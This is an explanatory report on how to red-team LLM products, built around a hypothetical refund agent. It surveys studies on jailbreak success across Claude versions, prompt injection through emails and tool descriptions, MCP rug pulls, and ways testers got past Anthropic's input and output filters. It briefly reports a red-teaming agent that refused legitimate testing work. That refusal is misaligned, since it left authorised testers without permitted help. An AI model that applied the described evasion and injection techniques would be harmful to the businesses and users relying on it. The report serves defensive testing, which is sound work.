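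A tester doesn't need to be a doctor if doctors have already written down what to look for. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, built medical knowledge into automated testing software and validated it against board-certified clinicians. In one test, the software took exam questions a model had answered correctly and altered them over up to five rounds, for example by adding a distracting story. Across the models, 94% of the previously correct answers became wrong. In another test, the software targeted rules physicians had written for grading answers, such as a requirement to send a patient to the emergency department.

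The 94% comes from software that kept trying until the model failed or the attempts ran out, so it doesn't measure the risk a typical patient faces. But it shows that experts can contribute once and software can reuse their work. The retailer could do the same, but someone would first have to write down its rule about bedding.

### What general filters miss in finance

A chatbot that recommends a share may break the rules that apply to an investment firm, even if the recommendation is polite and turns out well. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general safety filters would detect such problems. The team, mostly from Bloomberg, used data from four red-team events on systems that answer financial questions. The testers came from security, AI engineering and finance, and all were trained on a list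 of industry-specific risks, such as giving investment advice and disclosing non-public information.

The events produced 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs, which trained annotators labelled as safe or unsafe. Gehrmann and colleagues then tested four freely available filters on them. With default settings, the filters caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe inputs and between 1% and 12% of the unsafe outputs. Almost none of them flagged it when a user asked whether to buy a particular fund that day.

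Missing financial knowledge explains only part of this. The same filters caught 23% to 46% of inputs about violence, weapons and similar subjects, which they were designed to detect, and at most 17% of jailbreaks and prompt injections. The filters may have been weak and the examples hard. The study also compared filters with one another and had no group of testers without the training, so it is better evidence for using a list of financial risks than for hiring testers who know finance.

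Expertise can also prevent false alarms. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a system that summarises companies for investors. An engineer might worry about a user who asks whether a company has a history of employing child labour, but a finance specialist would recognise the question as routine research.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, argue that an attack success rate for a banking chatbot can mislead if the prompts have nothing to do with banking. They suggest separate scores for prompts inside and outside the chatbot's field. They give no data for this proposal, but there is some evidence that the surrounding material matters. *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found across eight harmful topics that three models were generally less guarded when the conversation contained specialist material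 that matched the topic. A test that starts with an empty conversation may therefore overstate the safety of a product that routinely handles specialist documents.

### Ranking failures by harm

Suppose that in one month the refund agent replies sarcastically to 200 messages and wrongly refunds opened bedding in 20. The sarcastic replies are ten times as common, but the bedding refunds cost far more. At £140 each, they come to £2,800, while the sarcasm costs £100 if ten customers complain and each gets a £10 voucher. A tester can count both kinds of failure but has to ask the retailer what each one costs.

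Some recent scoring systems try to include severity. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) proposes a score based on how serious a disclosure is, whether the response contains anything that reduces the risk, and how much the judges agree. When the automated attacker kept adapting over a longer conversation, it succeeded more often. It also obtained more serious and more usable financial information, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

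The same output can also deserve different ratings. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, grades help with hacking. Graders first score the request without looking at the reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A working scanner for security flaws is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target.

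### Failures without an attacker

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused his claim because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

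The sum was small, but the decision held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The chatbot gave the wrong answer without being attacked. It may not have used a language model, but a language model could easily make the same mistake. The reply to a grieving customer would have looked helpful to a tester, who could have recognised the error only by comparing it with the airline's policy. That policy was on a page the chatbot had linked to, and would have taken a few minutes to read.

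Errors of this kind can be frequent. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, put 222 ordinary questions, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever, to four public chatbots. They used no attacks and added no instructions. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot wrote each answer rated 21.6% to 43.2% of answers as problematic, depending on the chatbot, and 5% to 13% as unsafe. "Problematic" was a broad category that included poor writing and failing to ask a necessary question. Only one physician assessed each question. The team collected almost all the answers in late 2024, so current chatbots may do better. A jailbreak suite would not have included these questions, because a health chatbot is supposed to answer them.

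Red teams may systematically overlook what bothers ordinary users. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) used software to sort conversations by subject, then compared those from three red-team exercises with 3,165 that users of a commercial model had flagged as unsatisfactory. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but between 0.4% and 1.3% of those from the red teams, which spent more time on crime, hate speech, passwords and similar subjects. The comparison is rough because the exercises had different aims and the red teamers in *STAR* couldn't upload documents as ordinary users might. Even so, a company that relied on the red teams' conversations would have learned little about the largest group of complaints.

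Microsoft's team includes ordinary users in its threat models. In one set of tests, its members posed as chatbot users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended to harm themselves. The team is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that give testers examples of acceptable and risky replies.

### Wrongful refusals and the cost of defences

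A product can also fail by refusing. In one prompt, the clinicians asked what dose of mirtazapine, an antidepressant, to give a 92-year-old woman with insomnia and depression. GPT-4 said it couldn't help, and Chang and colleagues counted this as an inappropriate response. Jailbreak testers usually count a refusal as a success for the defender.

In cybersecurity, a model that refuses too readily mostly turns away people it should help, because requests for security help come overwhelmingly from developers, students and defenders, according to Oathout and colleagues. They count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. In September 2026 they tested six models with 1,849 prompts asking for help with hacking. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, gave harmful, usable help on 44% of them. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%. A model that refused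 everything would have scored 0% on this test, so they also write four versions of a prompt on the same topic and check whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

The wording of a request can affect a model's response more than it should. In a separate study of 2,390 real examples from a US college cyber-defence competition, Scale AI found that models refused to help authorised defenders whose requests sounded like an attacker's. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused a request but carried it out when it had a different introduction. Some refusals of harmless requests are deliberate. Anthropic says that the filters on its Fable 5 model block many harmless uses it would prefer to allow, because it wants a margin of safety.

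When attacks are rare, even a small error rate can affect many customers. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that if one message in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones, it blocks about 100 honest messages for every malicious one it receives. When they added financial risks to the filters' instructions, one filter caught 35% of unsafe inputs but also flagged 32.8% of 649 ordinary business questions. At that rate, it would block about 3,280 honest messages for every malicious one it receives.

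Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, suggest a way to weigh this cost against the benefit. They work for the security company Lakera, which runs Gandalf, an online game where players try to trick a model into revealing a password. The value of a defence is:

(1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness

Security can be the share of attackers who never succeed, and usefulness the share of ordinary users who finish without the defence blocking them. The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0, where only security counts, to 1, where only usefulness does. With two invented defences for the refund agent, the choice of λ decides which is better:

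| Defence | Attackers stopped | Customers who finish | Value if λ = 0.2 | Value if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 80% | 0.92 | 0.875 |
| Lenient | 85% | 98% | 0.876 | 0.915 |

A tester can measure the two percentages, but choosing λ is a business decision. A retailer that loses £140 to a successful attacker might choose a high value, while a bank might choose a low one.

Measuring usefulness also takes business context. Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 attack prompts from players and ran the same defences on two sets of harmless prompts: 1,000 general requests, and 60 legitimate requests that the team had written to resemble attacks. How much most defences appeared to hinder users differed greatly between the two sets, so the team advises developers to test with messages from their own application. The team also found that long defensive instructions made a model's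 replies shorter and changed their content even when the model refused nothing, a change that a tester who counts only refusals would miss. Shorter replies aren't always worse, and the study used only older OpenAI models.

### The case for outsiders

Many attacks need no knowledge of the target. The hijacking attacks that CAISI developed in one simulated workplace also worked in three other settings. But the test came with each malicious task and its success criteria already defined. The result is evidence that testers who don't know a business can find ways to attack its system, but not that they would recognise an improper refund.

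Testers without inside knowledge also resemble many real attackers. Someone who plants text in an email to the refund agent has probably never seen the retailer's internal procedures, and a tester who has studied them may find a weakness that no outsider would. But the returns policy is on the retailer's website, and a former employee may know the procedures by heart. Attackers can also know their field well. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 phishing (fraud by impersonation) web pages that seemed to have evaded an automated detector. The fraudsters had used simple tricks that drew on knowledge of the field, such as stretching a company's logo.

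Outsiders may also notice what insiders take for granted. Suppose the agent promises a customer "a credit of £60", which everyone at the retailer knows means a voucher. A tester from outside would expect the money back on a card, as the customer would, and might report the reply as misleading. A tester who had spent a morning with the refund staff might not notice the problem.

### Comparing briefed and unbriefed testers

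*STAR* ran a related experiment, although it compared demographic groups and not people with different knowledge of a business. Paid red teamers tried to make a model produce hate speech or stereotypes about particular groups. Members of the targeted group made about half of the attempts, and outsiders made the rest. Other people, some from the targeted group and some not, then judged the conversations.

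| | Members of the group | Outsiders | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 10% |
| Attacks that broke the intended rule | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| Conversations judged to break a rule | 45% | 39% | 1% |

Insiders had no clear advantage in finding failures, but they flagged more of them, a difference that was clear for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Weidinger and colleagues report that insiders more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model left a user's offensive remark unchallenged. There was no independent answer to check against, so flagging more failures doesn't necessarily mean insiders judged better. We can't infer from this study alone that the pattern holds for business knowledge, but if it does, a company would gain more from briefing the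 people who judge the results than from briefing the attackers.

For a direct test, the organisers would randomly assign testers of similar skill to two groups. One group would first spend half a day with the refund staff. The other would spend that time on general training, so that extra preparation couldn't explain the result. Both groups would then attack the same version of the refund agent for the same number of hours. The organisers would plant some failures that anyone could recognise, such as a leaked password, and some that depend on the retailer's rules, such as the refund for opened bedding.

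The organisers would have to measure finding, recognising and ranking failures separately. They could check the logs to see which planted failures each group triggered, whether or not the testers noticed. Both groups would then mark the failures in the same set of transcripts, including some with no failures, so that a tester who flagged everything would not look perceptive. Both would also rank the same failures by seriousness, and the organisers would compare the rankings with what the retailer would lose. The trial would need many testers, because with three in each group, one unusually good tester could decide the outcome, however many prompts the groups sent.

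The retailer can run a small version of the recognition test itself. It could give the same 50 transcripts to its red team and two refund clerks, ask everyone to mark the failures, and look at where they disagree.

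## How long a red-team result stays valid

A red-team result can go out of date in an afternoon if a retailer raises its refund limit, or stay useful for months if nothing relevant changes. A successful attack will probably keep working until somebody changes the system, but a clean result can become misleading as soon as an attacker thinks of a new trick.

### What can put a result out of date

Most changes to the refund agent call for only some of the tests, because they affect only some of the ways it could fail.

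| Change | Possible effect | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | The agent resists some attacks better and others worse | All tests that depend on the model's behaviour, including ordinary refund requests |
| The retailer fine-tunes the model on old conversations | Refusals weaken, or the agent copies mistakes that staff once made | The same tests, plus requests that resemble the training examples |
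| The product team edits the system prompt | A new line about being generous makes the agent accept feeble excuses | Disputed refunds and attempts to override the instructions |
| Somebody adds a help page | The agent applies a wrong rule, or obeys text hidden in the page | Questions that the page answers, and planted instructions |
| The retailer adds a parcel-tracking tool, or its supplier alters one | The agent misreads the tool's results, or obeys hostile text in a delivery note | Every task that uses the tool, and attacks that combine it with refunds |
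| Managers raise the refund limit from £200 to £500 | Each successful attack can cost more | A refund of £501, split refunds, and attacks on expensive orders |
| Somebody publishes a new attack | The old result overstates the agent's security | The new attack, with variants written for this agent |

A higher refund limit may not change the attack success rate, but it can increase the loss from each successful attack. Fifty fraudulent refunds of £480 cost £24,000, compared with £9,000 for 50 refunds of £180, so the old severity rating no longer applies.

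A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model unsafe. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list safety regression tests among the defences against such changes, and freshness checks for the documents an agent retrieves.

### Three Claude models under the same attacks

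The most detailed comparison of model versions is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). Franco tested three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The test set contained 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, crime and child safety.

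All three models faced two kinds of automated attack. In a tree search, an uncensored model writes several versions of a request, and the software drops those that make no progress and develops the others in response to the target's replies. In one-shot persuasion, the uncensored model rewrites the request once, for example by claiming authority or describing a hypothetical case, and gets no feedback from the target. When the software flagged an attack as successful, five judge models, each from a different company, reviewed the reply. Franco counted the attack as successful only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful.

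Each model faced 15,652 of these matched attacks, one of each kind per request.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Child-safety requests, tree search | 18.6% | 10.17% | 5.49% |
| Cybersecurity requests, both attacks | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

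A company that moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 without retesting would have relied on an attack success rate of 2.72%, when the same kinds of attack succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1. But child-safety failures under tree search fell from 76 to 41. The update made the model safer in one respect and less safe in others, so the fact that it was newer would not have been a good guide to its safety.

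Part of the difference comes from how often the models answered. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the matched attacks, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among attacks that got an answer, success rates were much closer for tree search, at 9.7% and 12.1%, but still far apart for persuasion, at 0.7% and 9.5%. Franco therefore regards the persuasion result as a real loss of robustness, and the tree-search result as largely a difference in how often the models answered.

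The comparison has a serious weakness because the attacker changed too. Franco used one uncensored Qwen model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one against Fable 5.1. The software that steered the tree search also used a different scorer. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all success rates, whereas most of the rise was in persuasion and the child-safety rate fell. This is reasonable, but the new attacker may be especially good at persuasion. Attacking Fable 5 with the newer model would settle the matter, and Franco has not done this. Franco treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size.

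The tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also included a set of fixed disguises, such as base64, and a loop that repeatedly refines one prompt, but the tests of Fable 5.1 included neither. All the tests left out safeguards that a finished product might add, such as its own instructions, filters and monitoring, and these would probably lower the rates. Nobody has checked the judges' verdicts against human ones on a large scale, and the ranking depends partly on how many judges have to agree. Opus 4.8 does worst if one or two are enough, while Fable 5 does best at every threshold.

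Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which the study doesn't cover. The study measured only jailbreaks, so it can't show whether a refund agent would pay more fraudulent refunds after the same update.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar mix of progress and relapse on ordinary programming requests. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues gave 119 coding tasks to 32 models from seven families, covering three successive releases of each family. They collected 100 programs per task from each model, then ran each program to see whether it worked and withstood an attack. In every family, the newest release wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest did. But some of the newest proprietary models again made memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun security checks each time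 they change models. An average score would not have shown these relapses, just as Fable 5.1's higher overall rate does not show its improvement on child safety.

### Why old attacks can still work

Other researchers have noticed more continuity between versions. In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) present a tool that evolves jailbreaks by combining and rewriting earlier ones. They remark that attacks developed for an early version of a model often work on later versions "with minimal adaptation", and give Grok 2, Grok 3 and Grok 4.1 as an example, but say they didn't measure how often this happens.

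This is compatible with Franco's results, because individual attacks can survive an update even when the overall success rate changes. Suppose 100 of 2,000 attacks work on an old model. After an update, 40 of them still work, and so do 80 others that used to fail. A tester who retries only the 100 old successes will find that many still work, while one who runs all 2,000 attacks will report that the success rate rose from 5% to 6%.

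*REPRO* was also unlikely to reveal a change in the success rate. The software kept searching until its judge accepted a reply, and in the main tests it succeeded with every request on all 36 models. A score of 100% for both an old and a new version shows that both can be broken, but not that they are equally easy to break. And if an old attack works only after adaptation, a retailer that replays the original wording will see a pass.

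Old attacks seem to become somewhat less effective. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that when researchers reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, success rates generally fell as the models got newer. This is consistent with Alotaibi and Ahmed, because an attack that works less often can still work often enough to be dangerous.

Broad conclusions may last longer than exact percentages. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and none in the Claude and GPT models that followed, even though Franco measured clearly different success rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Changes in success rate well below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak did not affect the conclusion that there were none.

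A score can also change because the test changed. The average resilience gap in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark fell from 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against treating this as direct evidence that models had become safer, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges.

### When tools and documents change

There is less evidence on tool changes, and much of it concerns ordinary mistakes. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. They altered one input at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the description of a tool. Each alteration removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. On average, scores fell by 21.8% on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other.

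Smaller edits sometimes did more damage than larger ones. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. Xu and colleagues explain that a false description produces no error message, so nothing alerts the agent to its mistake. They also read 30 failures by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that it rarely questioned the altered information. The study measured completed tasks, not resistance to attack, and the fourfold difference comes from only one model. Still, it is a good reason to retest even when only a sentence in a tool's description has changed.

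Suppose the retailer's courier redefines "delivered" to include parcels left at a collection point. The tracking tool has the same name and still works, but the refund agent may start refusing refunds to customers who never picked up their parcels. Testing the agent with a list of hostile emails would not reveal this.

Improving a tool can also change an agent's decisions. *AT-AT* (2026) presents software that automatically edits the tools an agent uses. In one test, an airline agent had to compare timestamps to decide whether a passenger qualified for a refund. When the software changed a tool to return the comparison directly, the agent gave a different response. A similar upgrade could make the retailer's old test results too pessimistic.

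An agent can make mistakes when the rules change but the documents it uses do not. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a case from regulated finance in which an automated feed delivered a new policy, but nobody had yet approved it for use. The agent kept following the old policy and ran unnecessary checks on customers. Internal auditors found the problem, which both the agent and its monitoring had missed. A retailer should therefore retest when its returns policy changes, even if nobody has changed the agent.

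Some tool changes are malicious. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to these systems, describes a "rug pull", in which a tool passes a security review and its provider then replaces the tool's description, adds a back door or redirects requests to another server. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper program that later starts searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading them. If the tool's name and version number stay the same, the user may not be asked to approve it again.

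Version numbers can miss innocent changes too. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to a set of tools over 77 days. One tool's pinned version did not change, but its output drift score rose from 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days. The paper also simulated a rug pull across 16 tasks. In 93 of the 1,476 calls that could be checked, the agent received a value that the approved server would not have returned. A check on the tool's identity cut this to 20 of 1,159, but it also refused 102 calls. A retailer that used such a check would have to decide what its agent should do when the check blocks an order lookup.

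Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how quickly entries change in the official MCP registry, a public directory of tool servers. Over 89 days in 2026, a median of 1.47% of records changed each day. If every change struck a server at random, about 36% of the records would have changed within 30 days:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

The measured figure was only 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. Among servers with enough observations, the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, and three-quarters never changed. Descriptions alone were more stable, with 3.3% changing in 30 days.

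Rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next, and it would have missed all new arrivals. Bharti instead recommends rechecking whenever the text changes and periodically rechecking everything. The software can detect an edit by storing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, and comparing it with a fresh one. The rechecking figures describe directory entries of up to 100 characters. They don't cover the longer descriptions that agents read, or what the tools actually do, so they can't show how long a red-team result stays valid.

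### New attacks, repairs and faulty connections

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes new attacks that got past a defence which had shown promising resistance to universal jailbreaks in earlier tests. Anthropic had used two filters, one for the user's request and one for the reply, to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Later testers found ways around both. They scattered a forbidden question through harmless-looking computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. They also got the model to answer in riddles or code words, which looked innocent to the reply filter because it could not see the question.

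The team responded with a filter that reads the reply together with the request, then had testers attack the new design. The testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate for the older design, which had 13 in 695,000. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend this repeated attack and repair, called a break-and-fix cycle, and Microsoft used it on its Phi-3 models.

A cycle for the refund agent might begin with an email that hides the sentence "approve this refund". The retailer adds a filter that discards emails containing that phrase. Testers then resend the original email to confirm the repair, and try "process this repayment" to see whether the filter stops other wordings. They also need to send genuine complaints, because the filter could create a new failure by discarding an honest customer's email that says, "Your colleague promised to approve this refund."

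Cunningham and colleagues also learned that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can act as jailbreaks. Even a perfect filter can't block messages that a configuration error sends past it. They recommend testing the complete system, although they don't say how many such bugs they found or describe any of them. For the retailer, this means sending some test emails through the real mail server after a software update. Passing the same text straight to the filter would not reveal that the mail server had stopped forwarding long messages to it.

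Cunningham and colleagues also recommend periodic human red teaming, because developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up tuning a system to a limited set of cases. They also report tests of a two-stage version of the new filters that uses less compute. Participants in a bounty programme found no jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. The result depended on who was attacking, so a second test could be worthwhile even when the system has not changed.

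### What rerunning old attacks can find

Regression testing is the easiest way to keep a result current. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest storing successful attacks by category and replaying them against every later version. For the refund agent, the stored set should also include ordinary requests that it once handled badly, such as the complaint about the kettle that "went bang".

Replaying a saved list of attacks can show that an old failure has returned. It can also reveal a new failure if an attack that never worked before succeeds, which is a good reason to keep some unsuccessful attacks on the list. But it can't reveal a weakness that no attack on the list tests. For example, if the retailer adds a tracking tool, a list written earlier won't include attacks hidden in delivery notes.

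A fixed list of attacks may detect few weaknesses. Franco's fixed disguises worked in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5 (0.04%). A company that used only these disguises might have concluded that neither model had any weaknesses left to worry about. Franco didn't run them on Fable 5.1, so nobody knows whether they would have revealed any sign of its weakness to persuasion.

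A different fixed list might have done so. One-shot persuasion doesn't depend on the target's replies, so a tester could save the rewritten requests and send the same text to the next model. That would also have removed the doubt about the change of attacker. Replaying old attacks shows whether the target has changed, while writing new ones shows what a present-day attacker might achieve.

A list made only of past successes can make a new model look safer than the old one when it isn't. Suppose the retailer saves 20 emails that each fooled the agent once, but each email works only 30% of the time. A second run on the same agent would produce about six successes. If the supplier replaced the model between the two runs, the retailer might mistake that drop for an improvement in the new model. To avoid this, testers should also run the list several times on the old version before the supplier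 withdraws it.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose the refund agent's true attack success rate rises from 2% to 5% after an update. A retailer would want to notice this, but a small test may not show it. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, known as the significance level, and requires an 80% chance of detecting the change when it is real, known as power. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new success rates, the number of attempts needed on each version is approximately:

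*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The constant 7.85 combines the two requirements. It is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, which are the values from the normal distribution for 5% significance and 80% power. For a rise from 2% to 5%, the calculation is:

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 585

The retailer therefore needs roughly 600 independent attempts on each version, or 1,200 in total. Smaller changes need many more.

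| Change in success rate | Attempts per version, approximately |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% to 5% | 600 |
| 2% to 10% | 135 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 |

With only 200 emails per version, the retailer would detect a rise from 2% to 5% about 37% of the time. It would typically see about four successes before the update and ten after, which looks alarming but could easily be chance. The researchers Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same problem when they removed parts of their tool to see which ones mattered. They used 50 requests per comparison and later calculated that they would have needed between 93 and 140.

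Sending the same attacks to both versions can reduce the number needed, because differences between the attacks no longer affect the comparison. In the most favourable case, where every attack that works on the old version also works on the new one, about 260 attacks would be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 2% to 5%. As with a clean result, rewordings of one trick don't count as independent attempts.

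Rare failures are even harder to compare. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against the final version of Anthropic's filters, and five in 569,000 against the version before it. At the earlier version's rate, they would have expected one or two in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that the final version was more secure.

Some retests need only a few attempts. If the payment software is supposed to reject every refund above £500, trying a £501 refund a few times through each available route will usually show whether the rule works. The retailer needs hundreds of attempts when it wants to know whether a success rate has changed.

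### When to test again

A retailer can retest on fixed dates, after particular changes, or continuously. None of the studies above compares these schedules directly, but their findings suggest where each one would fail.

| Schedule | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar-based, such as every three months | Silent changes, and attacks that became known since the last test | A problem that begins just after a test, for up to three months |
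| Change-triggered | Problems caused by changes that the retailer knows about | Silent changes by suppliers, and new attacks |
| Continuous, such as every night | Old failures that return without warning | Anything that the nightly attacks don't cover |

With quarterly tests, a problem that starts at a random time would last about six weeks on average before the next test. That delay may be acceptable if the problem is clumsily worded apologies, but probably not if the agent issues refunds. A quarterly test is also a good time for people to try new attacks that aren't on the nightly list.

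Change-triggered testing focuses effort on what has changed, and testers could use the table of changes to the refund agent as instructions. This approach depends on somebody noticing the change. Hashes help detect edits to prompts, help pages and tool descriptions, but they can't detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its description stays the same. A newly published attack should also trigger testing, even though the retailer's records would show no change.

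Continuous testing doesn't depend on anyone announcing a change, but it creates many opportunities for false alarms. If each nightly comparison has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and the nights are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 nights is about 79%. The retailer could require a second run before alerting staff, or pool 20 emails a night until it has 600. The pooled test would be more reliable but would take a month.

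The schedules work best together. The retailer could run a short automated list of tests every night, follow the table after each known change, and bring in human testers every few months or after a major change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt justifies running the automated list, since small edits can have surprising effects, but the human testers need to return only if those tests reveal a problem.

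All of this depends on knowing which system the testers examined. Their report should record the model version, the system prompt, the documents, the tools and their descriptions, the permissions, and the date of the attack list. The retailer also needs its supplier to announce model updates. Without those announcements, the retailer can't use the most important trigger in its table, and may first learn of a new model from an odd result in the nightly test.

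## How to divide a limited testing budget

The retailer could improve its testing with nightly automated attacks, a retest after every change, a morning with the refund staff or a week of attacks by skilled people, but these all draw on the same budget. Testers can cover more kinds of failure, spend longer on each one or test more often, and each choice leaves fewer days for the others. Automation eases this trade-off, but by less than you would expect from the headline figures.

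### What automation buys

Dreadnode, a company that sells AI red-teaming software, describes a red-teaming agent in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026). The agent takes instructions in ordinary language, picks attacks from a large library, runs them, scores the replies and writes up the findings. One operator used it, without writing any code, to test Meta's Llama Scout model against 68 goals, such as getting the model to write ransomware. In about three hours the agent ran 674 attacks, which took 7,727 individual tries, and the company reports a success rate of 85%.

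That rate is probably too high. It divides 573 scored findings by 674 attacks, but the paper also reports 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so only 62% of the attacks succeeded even partially. The 152 extra findings exactly match the number in the lowest severity band, so the software seems to have counted some refusals as successes. Even 62% is a high rate for an afternoon of testing.

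The test also used only three of the library's more than 45 attack types and sought only harmful or biased text from a bare model. Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment takes days. They did not compare their agent with expert testers, so their title's claim that it cuts the work from weeks to hours rests on the company's own account of how long manual work takes.

Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that Llama Scout is a mid-sized open model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about today's leading models. Dheekonda told the outlet that the attacking agent sometimes refused to prepare legitimate tests because its underlying model classified the operator's goal as harmful. The team therefore used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI both to write the attacks and to judge the replies.

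Automation also shifts some of the work from running attacks to reviewing findings. If a person needs five minutes to read each of the 573 findings, three hours of attacks lead to about 48 hours of reading, or six working days. Skipping the review is risky because the automated ranking may not match a business's priorities. The judge gave its maximum score both to a complete ransomware program and to a job description with gendered language. The software then ranked the ransomware as more serious, but a recruitment firm that uses the model to write job descriptions might care more about the gendered language.

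In an earlier Dreadnode study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles in which players attack a protected model. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. However, on some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, the successful manual players were about five times as fast.

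The comparison probably overstates the advantage of automation. Users chose their own method, and those who can write attack software may be better attackers anyway. The researchers also had to guess who had automated, partly from the number of requests. They initially labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so a session abandoned after four prompts counted as a failure of the manual method.

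The number of attempts is a poor measure of cost. Nasr and colleagues point out that although software often makes orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, it may still find more weaknesses per hour. They also warn that average results for human attackers include those of many beginners. A retailer would learn more by asking what a day of each kind of testing is likely to find.

### Work that Microsoft leaves to people

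Microsoft's red team relies heavily on PyRIT, its own free software for automated attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT generates variations on a prompt, runs known attack strategies and scores replies. It can also repeat an attack often enough to estimate its success rate.

They leave three kinds of decision to people: which risks matter most, how to combine weaknesses across a whole system, and what counts as a new kind of harm. People also judge replies that depend on culture or emotion. In a test for gender bias, the team wrote prompts that didn't specify a person's gender, using wording such as "a secretary", and sent each one to an image generator 50 times. Sending the prompts could be automated, but team members labelled the pictures by hand.

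Software and people could divide the testing of the refund agent in a similar way. Software can send 500 versions of an email claiming that a kettle arrived broken, and testers can check the payment records to see which ones got a refund. A person is more likely to notice a tactless reply, such as the agent suggesting a larger size to a widow who is returning her late husband's slippers.

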